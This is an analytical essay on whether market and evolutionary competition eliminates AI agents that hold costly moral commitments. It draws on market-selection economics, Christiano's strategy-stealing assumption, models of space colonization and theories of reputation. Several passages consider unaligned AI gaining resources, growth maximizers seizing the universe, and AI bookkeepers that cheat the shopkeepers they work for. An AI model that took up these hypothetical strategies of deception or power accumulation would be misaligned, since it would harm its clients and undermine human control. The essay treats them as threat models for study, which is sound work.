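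For example, suppose that each period either event A or event B occurs, and A has a 60 percent chance. An accurate trader puts 60 percent of its investment on A and 40 percent on B, while a mistaken one puts half on each. The accurate trader's wealth relative to its rival's rises by a fifth when A occurs (0.6/0.5) and falls by a fifth when B occurs (0.4/0.5). Because A is more common, the accurate trader gains on average. The mistaken trader's I is this average gain, 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, which is about 0.020, or 2 percent a period.

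The index does not include attitude to risk. When traders can trade freely, each trader's claim on consumption in some distant future depends on how patient it is and how likely it thought that future was. The combined effect of these two factors shrinks exponentially for the trader with the lower index, relative to its rival. A very cautious trader gives up its last units of consumption less readily, so it declines more slowly, but it still declines. Being more cautious than others does not by itself make a trader lose out in the long run. In such a market, restraint would push an agent out only if it reduced the agent's savings or accuracy.

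The result depends on complete markets, and Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) explains how it can fail without them. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset may bid its price so high that sensible traders prefer to spend their money now, which is the right decision for them but leaves them with less wealth later. Blume and Easley's longer survey works out an example in which two equally patient traders can invest in only one asset. One correctly expects the asset to double their money, and the other wrongly expects it to triple their money. The optimist saves more, and no security lets the accurate trader bet against the mistake. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half at first to 16 percent by the fifth period and 2.5 percent by the tenth.

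Growth can also overturn the result. If total resources keep growing, the winner depends partly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to each trader. Blume and Easley measure this with a number δ, which is below 1 and is higher for traders whose value for extra consumption falls more slowly. Each trader's index then gains δ multiplied by the economy's growth rate. In an economy growing by 10 percent a period, a trader with a discount factor of 0.94 would beat an equally accurate trader with 0.95 if its δ were more than about 0.11 higher. Traders with a high δ save more because they expect to value extra consumption even when everyone is rich.

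In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), Blume and Easley write that markets may fail to select accurate traders when patience and beliefs are correlated, for example if the best forecasters also spend the most.

### Firms that pay out their earnings

Friedman's claim about firms does not always hold once firms pay money to their owners. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, define profit as a firm's expected total payout to its owners, with later payments discounted. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate at random, and the firm fails if its capital falls to zero. They prove that a firm that maximizes profit in this sense will almost surely fail, and that its expected lifetime is finite.

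The proof depends on when such a firm stops saving. A small firm gains a lot from keeping a pound instead of paying it to its owners, because extra capital protects it against failure. As the firm grows, the protection is worth less and its investments bring smaller returns, until at some level of capital the pound is worth more to the owners. From then on the best policy is to pay out everything above that level, so the firm's capital never exceeds it. A run of losses can still wipe out a firm with that much capital, and a firm that keeps facing this risk will eventually fail.

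A firm that pays out a constant amount smaller than its average earnings does better. If it earns m a year on average, pays out w, starts with capital y and has yearly earnings with variance s, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w) · y / s)

as long as w is less than m. Otherwise the chance is zero. Suppose the firm earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 (so s is 400), and starts with 50. If it pays out nothing, it has a 92 percent chance of lasting forever. If it pays out 1 a year, a tenth of its average earnings, its chance is still 89 percent. At 5 a year it is 71 percent, and at 9 it is 22 percent. Starting with 56 instead of 50 would make up for the payment of 1 a year.

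An AI agent with a costly commitment is in the same position as a firm that pays dividends if its gifts come out of the capital that protects it from failure. Dividends and donations have the same effect in the formula. An agent that keeps a fixed reserve and gives away everything above it follows the same policy as Dutta and Radner's profit maximizer and is just as sure to fail. An agent that gives a steady amount, well below what it earns, can survive indefinitely. An ordinary profit-seeking firm doesn't maximize growth either, since it exists to pay its owners, and those payments weaken it as much as gifts of the same size would weaken an agent.

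Dutta and Radner show that firms can attract investors without maximizing profit. If firms differ in productivity, the more productive ones can pay investors the going rate of return and have money left over to use as they like. Some will use it to build up capital, and these firms can last. When new firms keep arriving in every period, almost all the firms left after a long time do not maximize profit.

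In the model, their result fails if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only copies that maximized profit, and no firm would have a surplus to spend on anything else. Any delay in copying, however short, restores the result. Owners can copy a software agent in minutes, so a market in AI agents may come closer to this exception than any market in human firms has, though scarce computing power would still limit how many copies could work at once.

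Surviving longer also doesn't guarantee owning more. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms that aim only to survive come to make up most of the population while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. In a market like that, which type had won would depend on whether one counted agents or resources.

### Giving as consumption

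None of these economists writes about charity, but their equations apply to it unchanged. When a trader in Blume and Easley's example consumes part of its wealth, the spending affects its future share only by reducing the fraction it invests. The effect is the same whether the money buys a yacht, famine relief or an evening composing music.

The argument against moral commitments therefore applies to spending of any kind, including spending on oneself. This makes it weaker than it first appears, because most real rivals do spend on themselves. Suppose one agent gives away 5 percent of its wealth every period and spends nothing else, while a selfish rival spends 10 percent on luxuries. With equal returns, the selfish agent's share of their combined wealth falls from half to a tenth in about 41 periods.

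Better judgment can also make up for the cost of a commitment. Suppose two agents bet on events A and B from the earlier example. The committed agent gives away 5 percent of its wealth each period and knows that A has a 60 percent chance. Its rival spends only 4 percent but thinks A and B are equally likely. The committed agent loses about 1 percent a period to its extra spending, while the rival loses about 2 percent to its mistake, so the committed agent's share of their combined wealth grows, reaching nine-tenths after roughly 230 periods. If the rival put the chance of A anywhere from 53 to 60 percent, it would gain instead because it spends less.

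Higher returns can also make up for giving. An agent that gives away a tenth of its gains keeps up with a growth maximizer earning 10 percent if it earns 11.1 percent. But nothing in the models suggests that committed agents forecast or invest better than others, and a growth maximizer has a strong incentive to close such a gap. The committed agent cannot outsave a rival that spends nothing on itself, either. Its remaining option is to become a goal maximizer, which saves just as much and gives later.

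This kind of patience is easier for some commitments than for others. An agent that wants as many good lives as possible over the next million years can invest now and spend later. It may also have an unusually high δ, because the billionth good life matters to it about as much as the first, whereas a person would value their billionth meal very little. In a growing economy, it would then tend to save more than a selfish agent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has used the same kind of reasoning about patience to argue that altruists need not lose ground. But an agent that wants to feed people who are hungry this year can't wait, and neither can one that refuses to cheat its customers, since it has to turn down dishonest deals as they come up.

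Trammell and Patel expect that once machines do all the work, wealth will go to the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated investors. In Blume and Easley's terms, patience means a higher β, and sophistication means a lower I or higher returns. Neither trait requires an investor to be selfish, but both leave it with little to spend until late in the process.

### What the models hold fixed

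These calculations assume that wealth moves between types but no agent learns, imitates others or otherwise changes its disposition. Blume and Easley defend this assumption for large financial markets, where trading may be much faster than learning. They think learning might be faster than trading in a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York. With a handicap of one percentage point, wealth takes 241 periods to move from an even split to nine to one, which leaves plenty of time for agents to copy their richer rivals. If they do, commitments could vanish much sooner than in the table. Commitments could also last longer if the growth maximizers came to care about something besides growth. Where there are only a few agents, luck could outweigh the handicap.

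The worked example also assumes that agents can't harm or help one another. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that when firms have enough market power to hurt each other, a firm may give up some of its own profit, and lower its own chance of surviving, to hurt profit-maximizing rivals even more. Suppose a spiteful firm lowers its own growth from 10 percent to 9.5 and its rival's to 8.5. It gains share about as fast as the growth maximizers did in the original example. An agent whose commitments rule out sabotage would be vulnerable to such a firm even if it gave nothing away. Theft would add to the danger, while gains from cooperation between committed agents would reduce it.

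Finally, a change in the rules can change the growth rates. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes Trammell and Patel's view that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". In the replicator equation, such a tax makes each type's fitness depend on its share. Suppose each type were a single owner, and the tax reduced its growth rate by two percentage points multiplied by its share of all wealth. At an even split, both would lose one point and the committed owner would still fall behind. As its share shrank, its tax rate would fall and its rival's would rise. At a share of 25 percent, the committed owner would pay half a point and its rival a point and a half. Both would then grow by 8.5 percent a period, so the committed owner would keep its quarter of the wealth while still giving away a tenth of its gains.

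## The reply that moral agents can copy any winning strategy

A committed agent needs no tax to protect it if it can postpone its spending until the competition is over. In 2013 Paul Christiano based a reply to the whole argument on this possibility. He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He wrote that people often talk as if competition were leading to a future of cut-throat rivalry and vanishing empathy, a picture he thought essentially mistaken.

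### Selection for patience

Christiano compares an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people to a rival that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The altruist would be foolish to start making people happy while its rival expanded unchecked. It will first survive, gather resources and defend itself, as the rival does, or join with others to stop the rival's expansion. The two differ only in what they finally do with their resources, after selection has ended.

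Selection does act on how much an agent cares about the distant future. Patient investors end up with more wealth, as the market-selection theorems show. Parents who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Citizens who care what government will look like in a century will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win victories today. Christiano concludes that if selection works efficiently, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then. Desires about one's own near future will fade, because agents that have them spend resources satisfying them.

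On this account, ordinary selfishness is also a handicap, but largely because human lives are short. A program that expected to run for a million years could want only its own pleasure and still save as patiently as any altruist.

Patient agents need not have decent aims, either. Christiano guessed that a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences, after successful bargaining, would be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of 10 and probably not by a factor of 1,000. He based this mostly on the views of academics and intellectuals, and admitted that they might be unrepresentative. He was optimistic partly because he thought altruists might produce most of the world's value even with 1 percent of its resources, since selfish agents have little reason to create large populations or to make sure that new minds enjoy their lives.

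### Why history may mislead

If selection favours patience whatever its purpose, we would expect billions of years of evolution to have produced more patient altruists. Christiano attributes their rarity to biological limits that machines may not share.

Natural selection could not produce long-range planners, so it produced animals that directly want the things that lead to growth. A rabbit breeds because it has urges that left its ancestors with many descendants, not because it has worked out that descendants would be useful. Christiano sees something similar in organizations. A company that values expansion for its own sake expands aggressively, while one that doesn't has trouble expanding as a means to something else without compromising its values. An agent that could plan properly, though, would expand whenever expansion served its aims, whatever they were.

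Living things also pass on their values unreliably. Children form their own views, and a charitable foundation can expand only by hiring staff, whose views pull it back towards those of the people available to hire. An altruist therefore gains little from having many successors if they are ordinary people. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could change this more fundamentally than anything else, because one generation could set the values of the next directly. An honest AI bookkeeper could open a second office run by an exact copy of itself, just as a ruthless one could.

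Christiano's reply depends on agents that can plan far ahead and pass on their aims intact. People have never had either ability to any great degree, so human history is weak evidence for or against the reply.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later named the idea after the strategy-stealing argument in game theory. In symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

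No such proof exists for the world at large, but *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) makes a similar claim about AI. It assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy with which it can "capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Flexible influence means resources such as money, computing power and political weight, which their owner can later use for almost any purpose.

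The assumption is only that nobody loses ground because of what they value. People whose AI systems serve them well should expect to keep about the share of the world's resources they started with, whether that was 70 percent or 10 percent.

In one of many objections under the post, a commenter called Wei Dai argued that people care less about the distant future than an AI might. Christiano had suggested counting only people's long-term preferences, which gives a more patient AI a one-time advantage and leaves the rest of the contest unchanged. Suppose people and an unaligned AI each control half of all resources, or 50 units, and people spend 10 units on their own lives while the AI saves everything. People then have 40 of the remaining 90 units, or 44 percent, and they keep that share if both sides invest equally well. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of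 what the universe might have offered, especially if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term.

Wei Dai's other main objection was that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that defers to its user will act on the user's errors. Christiano answered that such an AI need not follow narrow instructions like a plan to start a car company. It could follow the user's broader wish to gain influence and keep control of it, using what smarter systems know about which resources will prove useful. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano described users' wishes narrowly when arguing that such AI was safe and broadly when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano denied that this hid an important problem. But he agreed that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", and he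 said this failure probably belonged in his post.

### Patient fanatics and hesitant altruists

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) restates the 2013 argument in three steps and disputes all three. The steps are that people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it, that their values are roughly decent, and that a future under their influence will therefore be good.

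He first applies the replicator equation to a case that favours Christiano. People who care about the long term and have decent values make up 1 percent of a population and spread 50 percent faster per year than everyone else. They reach 10 percent within 5 years and 60 percent within 10. Then he adds a group of fanatics, who also care intensely about the future but want something terrible. They begin at 0.2 percent and spread 20 percent faster than the decent group. The decent group now climbs to just over 20 percent after about eight years and then shrinks, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

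Crawford chose these rates to illustrate a possibility, and he doesn't expect any one group to keep such a lead. In another of his examples, ten fanatical movements each begin with 9.5 percent of the population and take turns surging, so that at any moment one has a rate of 2 and the other nine have a rate of 0.8. A decent group that begins with 5 percent and has a steady rate of 1.5 can eventually outnumber them, even though some movement is always spreading faster, because the movements' rates average only 0.92 over a full cycle.

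The fanatics are patient too, so they don't refute the claim that selection favours patience. They also often make heavy sacrifices for their beliefs. Crawford's example therefore counts against Christiano's hope about which values will win, but it doesn't support the claim that competition removes every costly commitment.

His remarks on ruthlessness bear more directly on copying. Fanatics are more willing to seize power, break moral rules and silence critics, so they may have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Decent people who think about the long term are likely to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they take the size of the stakes seriously, know how little they can predict, and suspect that their own values might change on reflection. Decent agents could copy the fanatics' strategy only by giving up this caution, which is part of their outlook.

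Crawford adds that people with short-term aims can shape the future without trying to, and cites Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. The example shows that impatient people can have lasting effects, but Christiano's argument is about shares of resources, and such side effects don't increase the share that impatient people hold. The example better supports Crawford's broader conclusion that nobody has a principled way to put a probability on the future going well.

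### Burning the cosmic commons

The trade-off is sharpest in space settlement, because resources that settlers use to live well at one star can't be used to reach the next. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists spreading between "oases" such as stars. Small craft called seeds land at an oasis, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands at one first keeps it. Hanson also assumes that colonists differ in what they value, that each colony acts for itself, and that the process has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

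Suppose a colony has collected resources R by the time it launches its seeds, each seed costs C, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. The expected number of daughter colonies, while empty oases are still plentiful, is

G = R / (C · A)

For example, if a colony has a million units of resources, a seed takes 10 units to make and one seed in a thousand survives, G is 100. This colony could spend 99 percent of its wealth on art and still replace itself. But a rival in the same position could replace itself much earlier by launching its seeds as soon as it had 10,000 units. Its descendants would pull ahead, and the same reasoning would then apply to any slack among them. Hanson proves that G equals 1 at a stable leading edge, which means that on average only one of all the seeds a colony launches survives to found another, and no resources remain for art.

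Colonists at the front would also spend enormous sums on small improvements. Suppose hazards destroy seeds at a constant rate per light-year, and only one ordinary seed in a trillion arrives. A seed twice as hard faces half the hazard, so its chance of arriving is the square root of one in a trillion, or one in a million. Using the harder seed would be worthwhile even if it cost almost a million times as much.

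Hanson compares the colonization wave to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind would still have their ancestors' preferences, so they would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilizations. He acknowledges that the model barely considers slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences and leaves out possible property rights and cooperation between colonies behind the front.

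In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) retold the model for general readers and gave its assumptions at least a 5 percent chance of applying well to at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants in a million years. This version leaves more room for other ways of life, because the race selects only weakly against colonists who, once far behind the front, divert a tiny fraction of their resources to settling down. Hanson assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading one, so those who stay could hold their star and repopulate the abandoned stars nearby. Their behavior there would depend on dispositions that the race had hardly selected for or against.

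The 2008 version also argues that a government could still prevent the race while the economy around Earth is growing fast, because later and better ships can overrun anyone who breaks away early. Once growth slows and a varied enough group of colonists is far enough out and moving fast, no threat or reward from home can catch up with them.

### A handicap of one part in a trillion

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, answered the wildfire picture in a 2012 blog post. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts maximize growth. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also travel at nearly full speed until they reached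 the most distant galaxies, and only then start creating welfare.

The Eudaimonians' one unavoidable handicap is carrying the instruction to create welfare later. The fastest settlers would probably be self-replicating probes. Each would need an AI to guide it, star charts and a library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might add a billionth to this, and could be as short as an order to obey messages that follow behind the settlement front. Fuel, engines, shields and factories might weigh thousands of times more than the data storage, so the instruction might slow a probe by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which light crosses in less than four days. Uneven distances between stars, meteorite impacts and supernovas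 would affect the probes' progress far more.

These figures are guesses about machines that nobody has designed, and Shulman presents them as such. His conclusion holds even if they are inexact, though only because the reachable universe is finite. If probes could keep reaching empty galaxies forever, even a handicap of one trillionth would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But distant galaxies are receding, the more distant ones faster, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years, and a tiny handicap can't add up to much over that distance.

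Like Bostrom, Shulman expected error-checking to protect the instructions from copying mistakes.

In a comment under the post, Hanson agreed that settlers who held much of the early front could end up with much of the unburned territory, provided they first competed as aggressively as everyone else. But he said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. They disagreed more about who would make the decisions than about the physics. Hanson assumed colonists who adapt to circumstances and vary from one colony to the next, while Shulman assumed probes that carry out a plan fixed before launch.

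The number of stops on the journey also matters. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so evolution acts over many generations. If probes could cross very long distances in one flight, settlement would take few generations. Suppose that settlers with a welfare commitment leave one part in a million fewer descendants per generation than their rivals. Crossing 10 billion light-years in hops of 10 light-years takes a billion generations, after which the committed lineage would have virtually disappeared relative to its rivals. In hops of 100 million light-years, the crossing takes 100 generations, and the lineage would shrink by one part in ten thousand relative to its rivals. If the disadvantage were one part in a trillion, as in Shulman's guess about speed, the lineage would shrink by only about a thousandth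 even over a billion generations.

### Workers, owners and beneficiaries

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith examines how far this reply can go. He separates labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Most people today work largely for their own welfare, so they fill all three roles.

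This separation answers one version of the worry. Carlsmith thinks humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost all work. But AI workers could be as fast and single-minded as any rival's and give their earnings to people, who could spend them on slow, inefficient, enjoyable lives. Carlsmith admits this is a strange picture and that real minds may not split so neatly.

Carlsmith also sets aside the extra cost of getting an AI to pursue good aims at all, which researchers call an alignment tax. Even if engineers solved that problem and good agents had workers as capable as anyone's, good agents might still lose because of what their values require. He describes several ways this could happen.

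Some values forbid certain methods. An agent that wants to cover the universe in paperclips, a stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, will lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it do so. An honest agent can't copy those methods and remain honest. Christiano's argument came out of a tradition that judges actions by their results. Carlsmith thinks copying seems natural in that tradition because all the agents act the same way until the end. It seems much less natural to anyone who believes that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve.

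The winning strategy might also be harmful, for example if it relied on suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An altruist that copied it would then create the harm it wanted to prevent. Liberal societies have done well against dictatorships, but Carlsmith regards a century of success as thin evidence about all possible political arrangements. The size of the harm also matters. A commenter on Shulman's post worried that space probes might be conscious and that each one lost might feel as if it were starving. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computing, so any suffering on the way would be small compared with the welfare created afterwards.

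Good agents may have vulnerable beings to look after, such as biological humans, who need food, air and protection from disease. A rival with nobody to protect could save those resources and threaten the people its opponent cares about. Good agents may also care what their successors value, and so spend resources on checks that keep values from drifting. A rival that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the checks.

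Incaution is another advantage that moral agents would find hard to copy, because hurrying means giving up reflection. An agent that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering will act sooner than one that does, even if the answer would horrify it. A commenter on the talk said that a race to launch space probes early would put anyone who wanted time to reflect first at a disadvantage. Crawford expects careful altruists to hesitate in this way. Carlsmith also mentions persuasion, since some values may be easier to spread.

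One questioner pointed out that many of these asymmetries could work in either direction, because a bad agent might also have scruples or dependants. Carlsmith agreed that his method was a little unfair. To show that copying fails, he can pick whichever rival gives good values the most trouble, even if that rival never arises. Some bad values might even lose to good ones. The strategy-stealing assumption could therefore be false in general while good agents still kept up with the competitors they actually met. Carlsmith worries most about the growth maximizer, whose only aim is what competition rewards.

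### A rival that burns galaxies for speed

Carlsmith imagines growth maximizers that arrive in a galaxy and burn it up as fast as possible to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. An altruist that wants to fill galaxies with happy people doesn't want to do this, and neither does a paperclip maximizer, which needs the matter for paperclips. Those two could both gain by agreeing to stop the burning, but a growth maximizer would gain nothing from the deal.

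Suppose the altruist refuses to copy the burning and travels 1 percent more slowly. Two civilizations start 10 light-years apart at the same moment, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. The slower one ends up with a roughly spherical region, while the faster one flies around it and takes everything outside. If space stays still and both speeds are constant, the width of the slower side's region is approximately

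starting distance / fractional difference in speed

If the difference is 1 percent, the altruist gets a region about 1,000 light-years across, which is tiny compared with the billions of light-years that are reachable. With Shulman's figure of a trillionth, the formula gives 10 trillion light-years, far more than anyone could reach, so the two sides split the reachable universe almost evenly. A difference of a billionth gives 10 billion light-years, and if settlers could reach that far in every direction, the altruist would get about an eighth of the total.

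Starting farther apart would help the slower civilization a great deal. If two civilizations began 100 million light-years apart and differed in speed by 1 percent, the slower one could still get a region 10 billion light-years across. But AI systems made on Earth would all start in the same place, so their speeds would have to match very closely.

If burning galaxies increases speed, the altruist has to burn them too, as Shulman accepted. His Eudaimonians at first burn resources for speed wherever doing so leaves them with more to turn into worthwhile lives in the end. But burning the last galaxies they reach would be pointless, because there is nowhere further to go from them, and he expects the Eudaimonians to cut back well before then, as empty stars run out.

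How much would remain depends on when they could stop burning galaxies without losing territory. Suppose they burned every galaxy until they had covered nine-tenths of the distance and spared the rest. The outermost tenth of a sphere's radius contains 27 percent of its volume (1 − 0.9³), so copying would preserve their half of the territory but leave only about 27 percent of its galaxies. Shulman reckoned that an even split without waste could be half as good as having the whole universe. In this example the altruist ends up with between 13 and 14 percent of the universe.

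This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that burning a whole galaxy always gives a useful boost. Nobody knows whether it would. Shulman suggests that a desperate settler might, for example, dismantle entire solar systems to build many-stage rockets with a 1-in-10-trillion chance of catching up with the front. Such projects would hardly speed up the Locusts, so the Eudaimonians would be under little pressure to copy them. Carlsmith says the answer depends on the physics of space settlement, in which he is not an expert.

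Anyone who relies on this scenario also has to explain where the growth maximizer comes from. Shulman doubted that many people would back a project to launch one, since the first probes would take huge resources to launch and probes with a purpose beyond growth could offer their backers something. Carlsmith's answer is that the drift towards valuing power for its own sake could produce growth maximizers without anyone building one on purpose.

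### Can settlers hold what they reach?

In the example above, each side keeps whatever it reaches first. If growth maximizers could take settled galaxies by force, the altruist might lose even its own region, or use most of its resources for weapons. Growth maximizers wouldn't mind an arms race, so a treaty to prevent one wouldn't tempt them.

Distance gives defenders some protection, even though a laser beam arrives without warning because nothing travels faster than light. As 80,000 Hours explained in 2026, someone firing from the Andromeda galaxy at the Milky Way sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can still hit stars, because they move predictably enough, but a habitat or computer that keeps changing course could by then be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

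A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) describes a different problem for an invasion fleet. Equipment at home can help launch the ships, but nothing at the destination will help them stop, so they must carry fuel for braking and use more energy to accelerate that fuel. A projectile that smashes into its target doesn't need to brake, but it captures nothing. Hanson likewise assumed that invaders would lose more than they gained, though he thought attackers might have the resources for weapons that destroyed an oasis from a distance.

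One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence was about 80 percent likely to have the advantage in space, and inferred that letting growth maximizers compete freely would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value on average. The commenter argued that whoever reached a place first could protect it with a small fraction of its resources unless an attacker spent far more. This might fail if the structures that make the best use of a star's energy were too big to dodge attacks. It might also fail if attackers could set off chain reactions such as vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a different state and destroys whatever is there. The commenter thought it about 40 percent likely that some agent could trigger vacuum decay, but treated it as a separate danger because the attacker would gain no resources. Another participant complained that the 80 percent estimate came with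 no explanation, and Carlsmith said in the talk that he was surprised by how confident people were about such things.

Even if the 80 percent is right, the 20 percent doesn't follow from it. Defence may take few resources, but it protects only what an altruist has already reached. In the example with a 1 percent difference in speed, the altruist could defend its region perfectly and still lose nearly all of the universe, because the growth maximizer got to the rest first. The altruist must both keep pace and be able to hold what it settles, so Shulman's argument and the argument about defence both have to succeed.

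Neither helps much on Earth, where competing firms are not millions of light-years apart and a customer can switch bookkeepers in an afternoon.

### What the bookkeeper could copy

The bookkeeper with costly commitments gave to famine relief, refused dishonest clients and spent computing time on music. Copying its rival would affect each of these practices differently.

An agent committed to giving could postpone its gifts, and might gain a lot by waiting. Take two agents that each earn 10 percent a year. One gives away a tenth of its gains every year. After fifty years it has 74 times its original capital and has given away about 8 times the original amount. The other gives nothing for fifty years and has 117 times its original capital. It could then give away 43 times what it started with and still be as rich as the steady giver. Under Christiano's reply, commitments of this kind are not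 a handicap, so long as the cause can wait.

The reply doesn't work for a commitment to refuse dishonest clients, because an agent can't postpone refusing them and still keep the commitment. A bookkeeping agent that helps shopkeepers hide income now and intends to become honest in fifty years has dropped it.

Agents can postpone music, as they can postpone gifts, but they may not need to. Under Carlsmith's division of labour, the firm's workers don't have to enjoy anything if an owner who does can spend the profits. Consciousness might survive in the same way, with unconscious workers earning money for conscious owners. Consciousness and leisure would then no longer handicap production, but the owners would depend on workers who did everything and on whatever kept those workers loyal.

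Postponing giving has its own disadvantages. For fifty years the agent must behave like a growth maximizer, and every copy it makes must still intend to stop. Shulman expected software to manage this with few resources, and his argument is strongest for a probe that follows a fixed plan. An agent that learns, edits itself and competes every day has more chances to lose its purpose, and protecting that purpose takes resources that a growth maximizer never has to spend. Until the agent starts giving, outsiders cannot easily tell it from a growth maximizer, so it also misses out on any trust or business that visible giving would have won.

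## Models in which moral commitments pay for themselves

An agent that postpones its moral commitments gives up whatever they could have earned it in the meantime. In several models, these earnings exceed the cost of the commitments. The agent still loses something each time it acts honestly or generously, but its disposition changes how others treat it or which agents it deals with, so it can end up richer than a growth maximizer would in its place.

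### What a reputation for honesty is worth

The economist Robert Frank studied problems that people can solve only by binding themselves to do something they will later not want to do. His 1987 paper, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses the example of blushing. A blush embarrasses a liar, but people known to blush when they lie benefit in deals that depend on trust. In his 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, Frank argued that emotions bind people in this way. Guilt stops people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes victims punish a cheat even when they lose more by doing so than they recover.

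Suppose shopkeepers offer AI bookkeepers two kinds of work. Routine data entry earns an agent 10. Full control of a shop's accounts earns an honest agent 30 and a cheat 50, because the cheat also skims money, so honesty costs 20 per job. Shopkeepers hand over their accounts only to agents that seem honest, and honest agents seem honest 90 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for cheats. The honest agent then earns an average of 28 per client (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10), and the cheat earns 22 (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10).

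In general, honesty pays if

h · G > d · T

Here h and d are the chances that a client trusts an honest agent and a cheat, G is what an honest agent gains from being trusted, and T is what a cheat gains. In the example G is 20 and T is 40, so honest agents earn more only if clients trust them more than twice as often as they trust cheats. If cheats could pass as honest 60 percent of the time, they would earn 34, more than honest agents.

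A second condition is that clients must gain from trusting agents that seem honest. Suppose a shopkeeper gains 20 from an honest bookkeeper and loses 40 to a cheat. With the original detection rates, this trust is worthwhile only if more than 40 percent of all agents are honest. Below that, nobody hands over accounts, every agent earns 10, and honesty brings no advantage. So honesty can be profitable once it is common, yet fail to spread when few agents are honest. Better detection lowers the threshold. If only 5 percent of cheats passed as honest, 10 percent honest agents would be enough.

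The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) doubts that people can reliably signal their dispositions, through involuntary facial expressions or otherwise. He sides with Thomas Hobbes, who thought rational self-interest could explain most human cooperation. Repeated business can make honesty profitable. If a shopkeeper catches an agent cheating and gives it only routine work from then on, the agent might gain 20 once and lose 20 on every later job. Honesty then pays whenever the chance of another job, each time, is above one half. An agent that is honest for this reason has no costly commitment and will cheat as soon as it expects no more business.

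Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, admires Frank's theory but has a similar doubt, because faking an emotion seems easy and many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may fail mainly because people find them out and remember, in which case reputation matters more than emotional signals such as blushing.

### Why some cheats remain

Frank's argument doesn't predict that everyone will be honest. In *The Rational Bully*, the economist David Friedman explains that if everyone were honest, employers would stop checking, and a moderately competent liar could collect both the higher wages that honesty earns and the profits of dishonesty.

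In the bookkeeping example, suppose a shopkeeper can pay 2 to learn an agent's true character. The check is worthwhile if the expected loss to cheats, 40 times their share of all agents, is more than 2, that is, if cheats make up more than 5 percent of agents. Above that level, shopkeepers check, cheats get only routine work, and their share falls. Below it, shopkeepers stop checking and the share grows. The market therefore settles at about 5 percent cheats. If a check cost 8, it would settle at about 20 percent. If a check cost more than about 13, shopkeepers would never buy one, and cheats would multiply until clients stopped trusting any agent.

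Frank also concludes in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that a society has more cheats when detecting character takes more effort. If every cheat were born with a letter D on the forehead, cheats could deal only with one another and would die out.

### Commitments that pay without being kind

The same mechanism can reward greed and vengefulness. Suppose two agents have four coins to divide. One proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. A responder that accepts any gain will get one coin, but one with a firm reputation for refusing anything less than two will get two, because the proposer has no better option. This commitment benefits only the agent that has it. It also works only when proposers cannot choose their partners, since they would otherwise avoid the stubborn responder. Free choice of partners tends instead to reward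 commitments that benefit the partner.

In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007) considered agents whose preferences depart from their real payoffs in some direction, such as kindness, spite or overconfidence. They proved that in almost every game, some degree of almost any such distortion raises the agent's real payoff, because opponents who know about it change their own behaviour. Selection that rewards real payoffs therefore doesn't produce a population of pure payoff maximizers. This can remain true when opponents observe preferences imperfectly.

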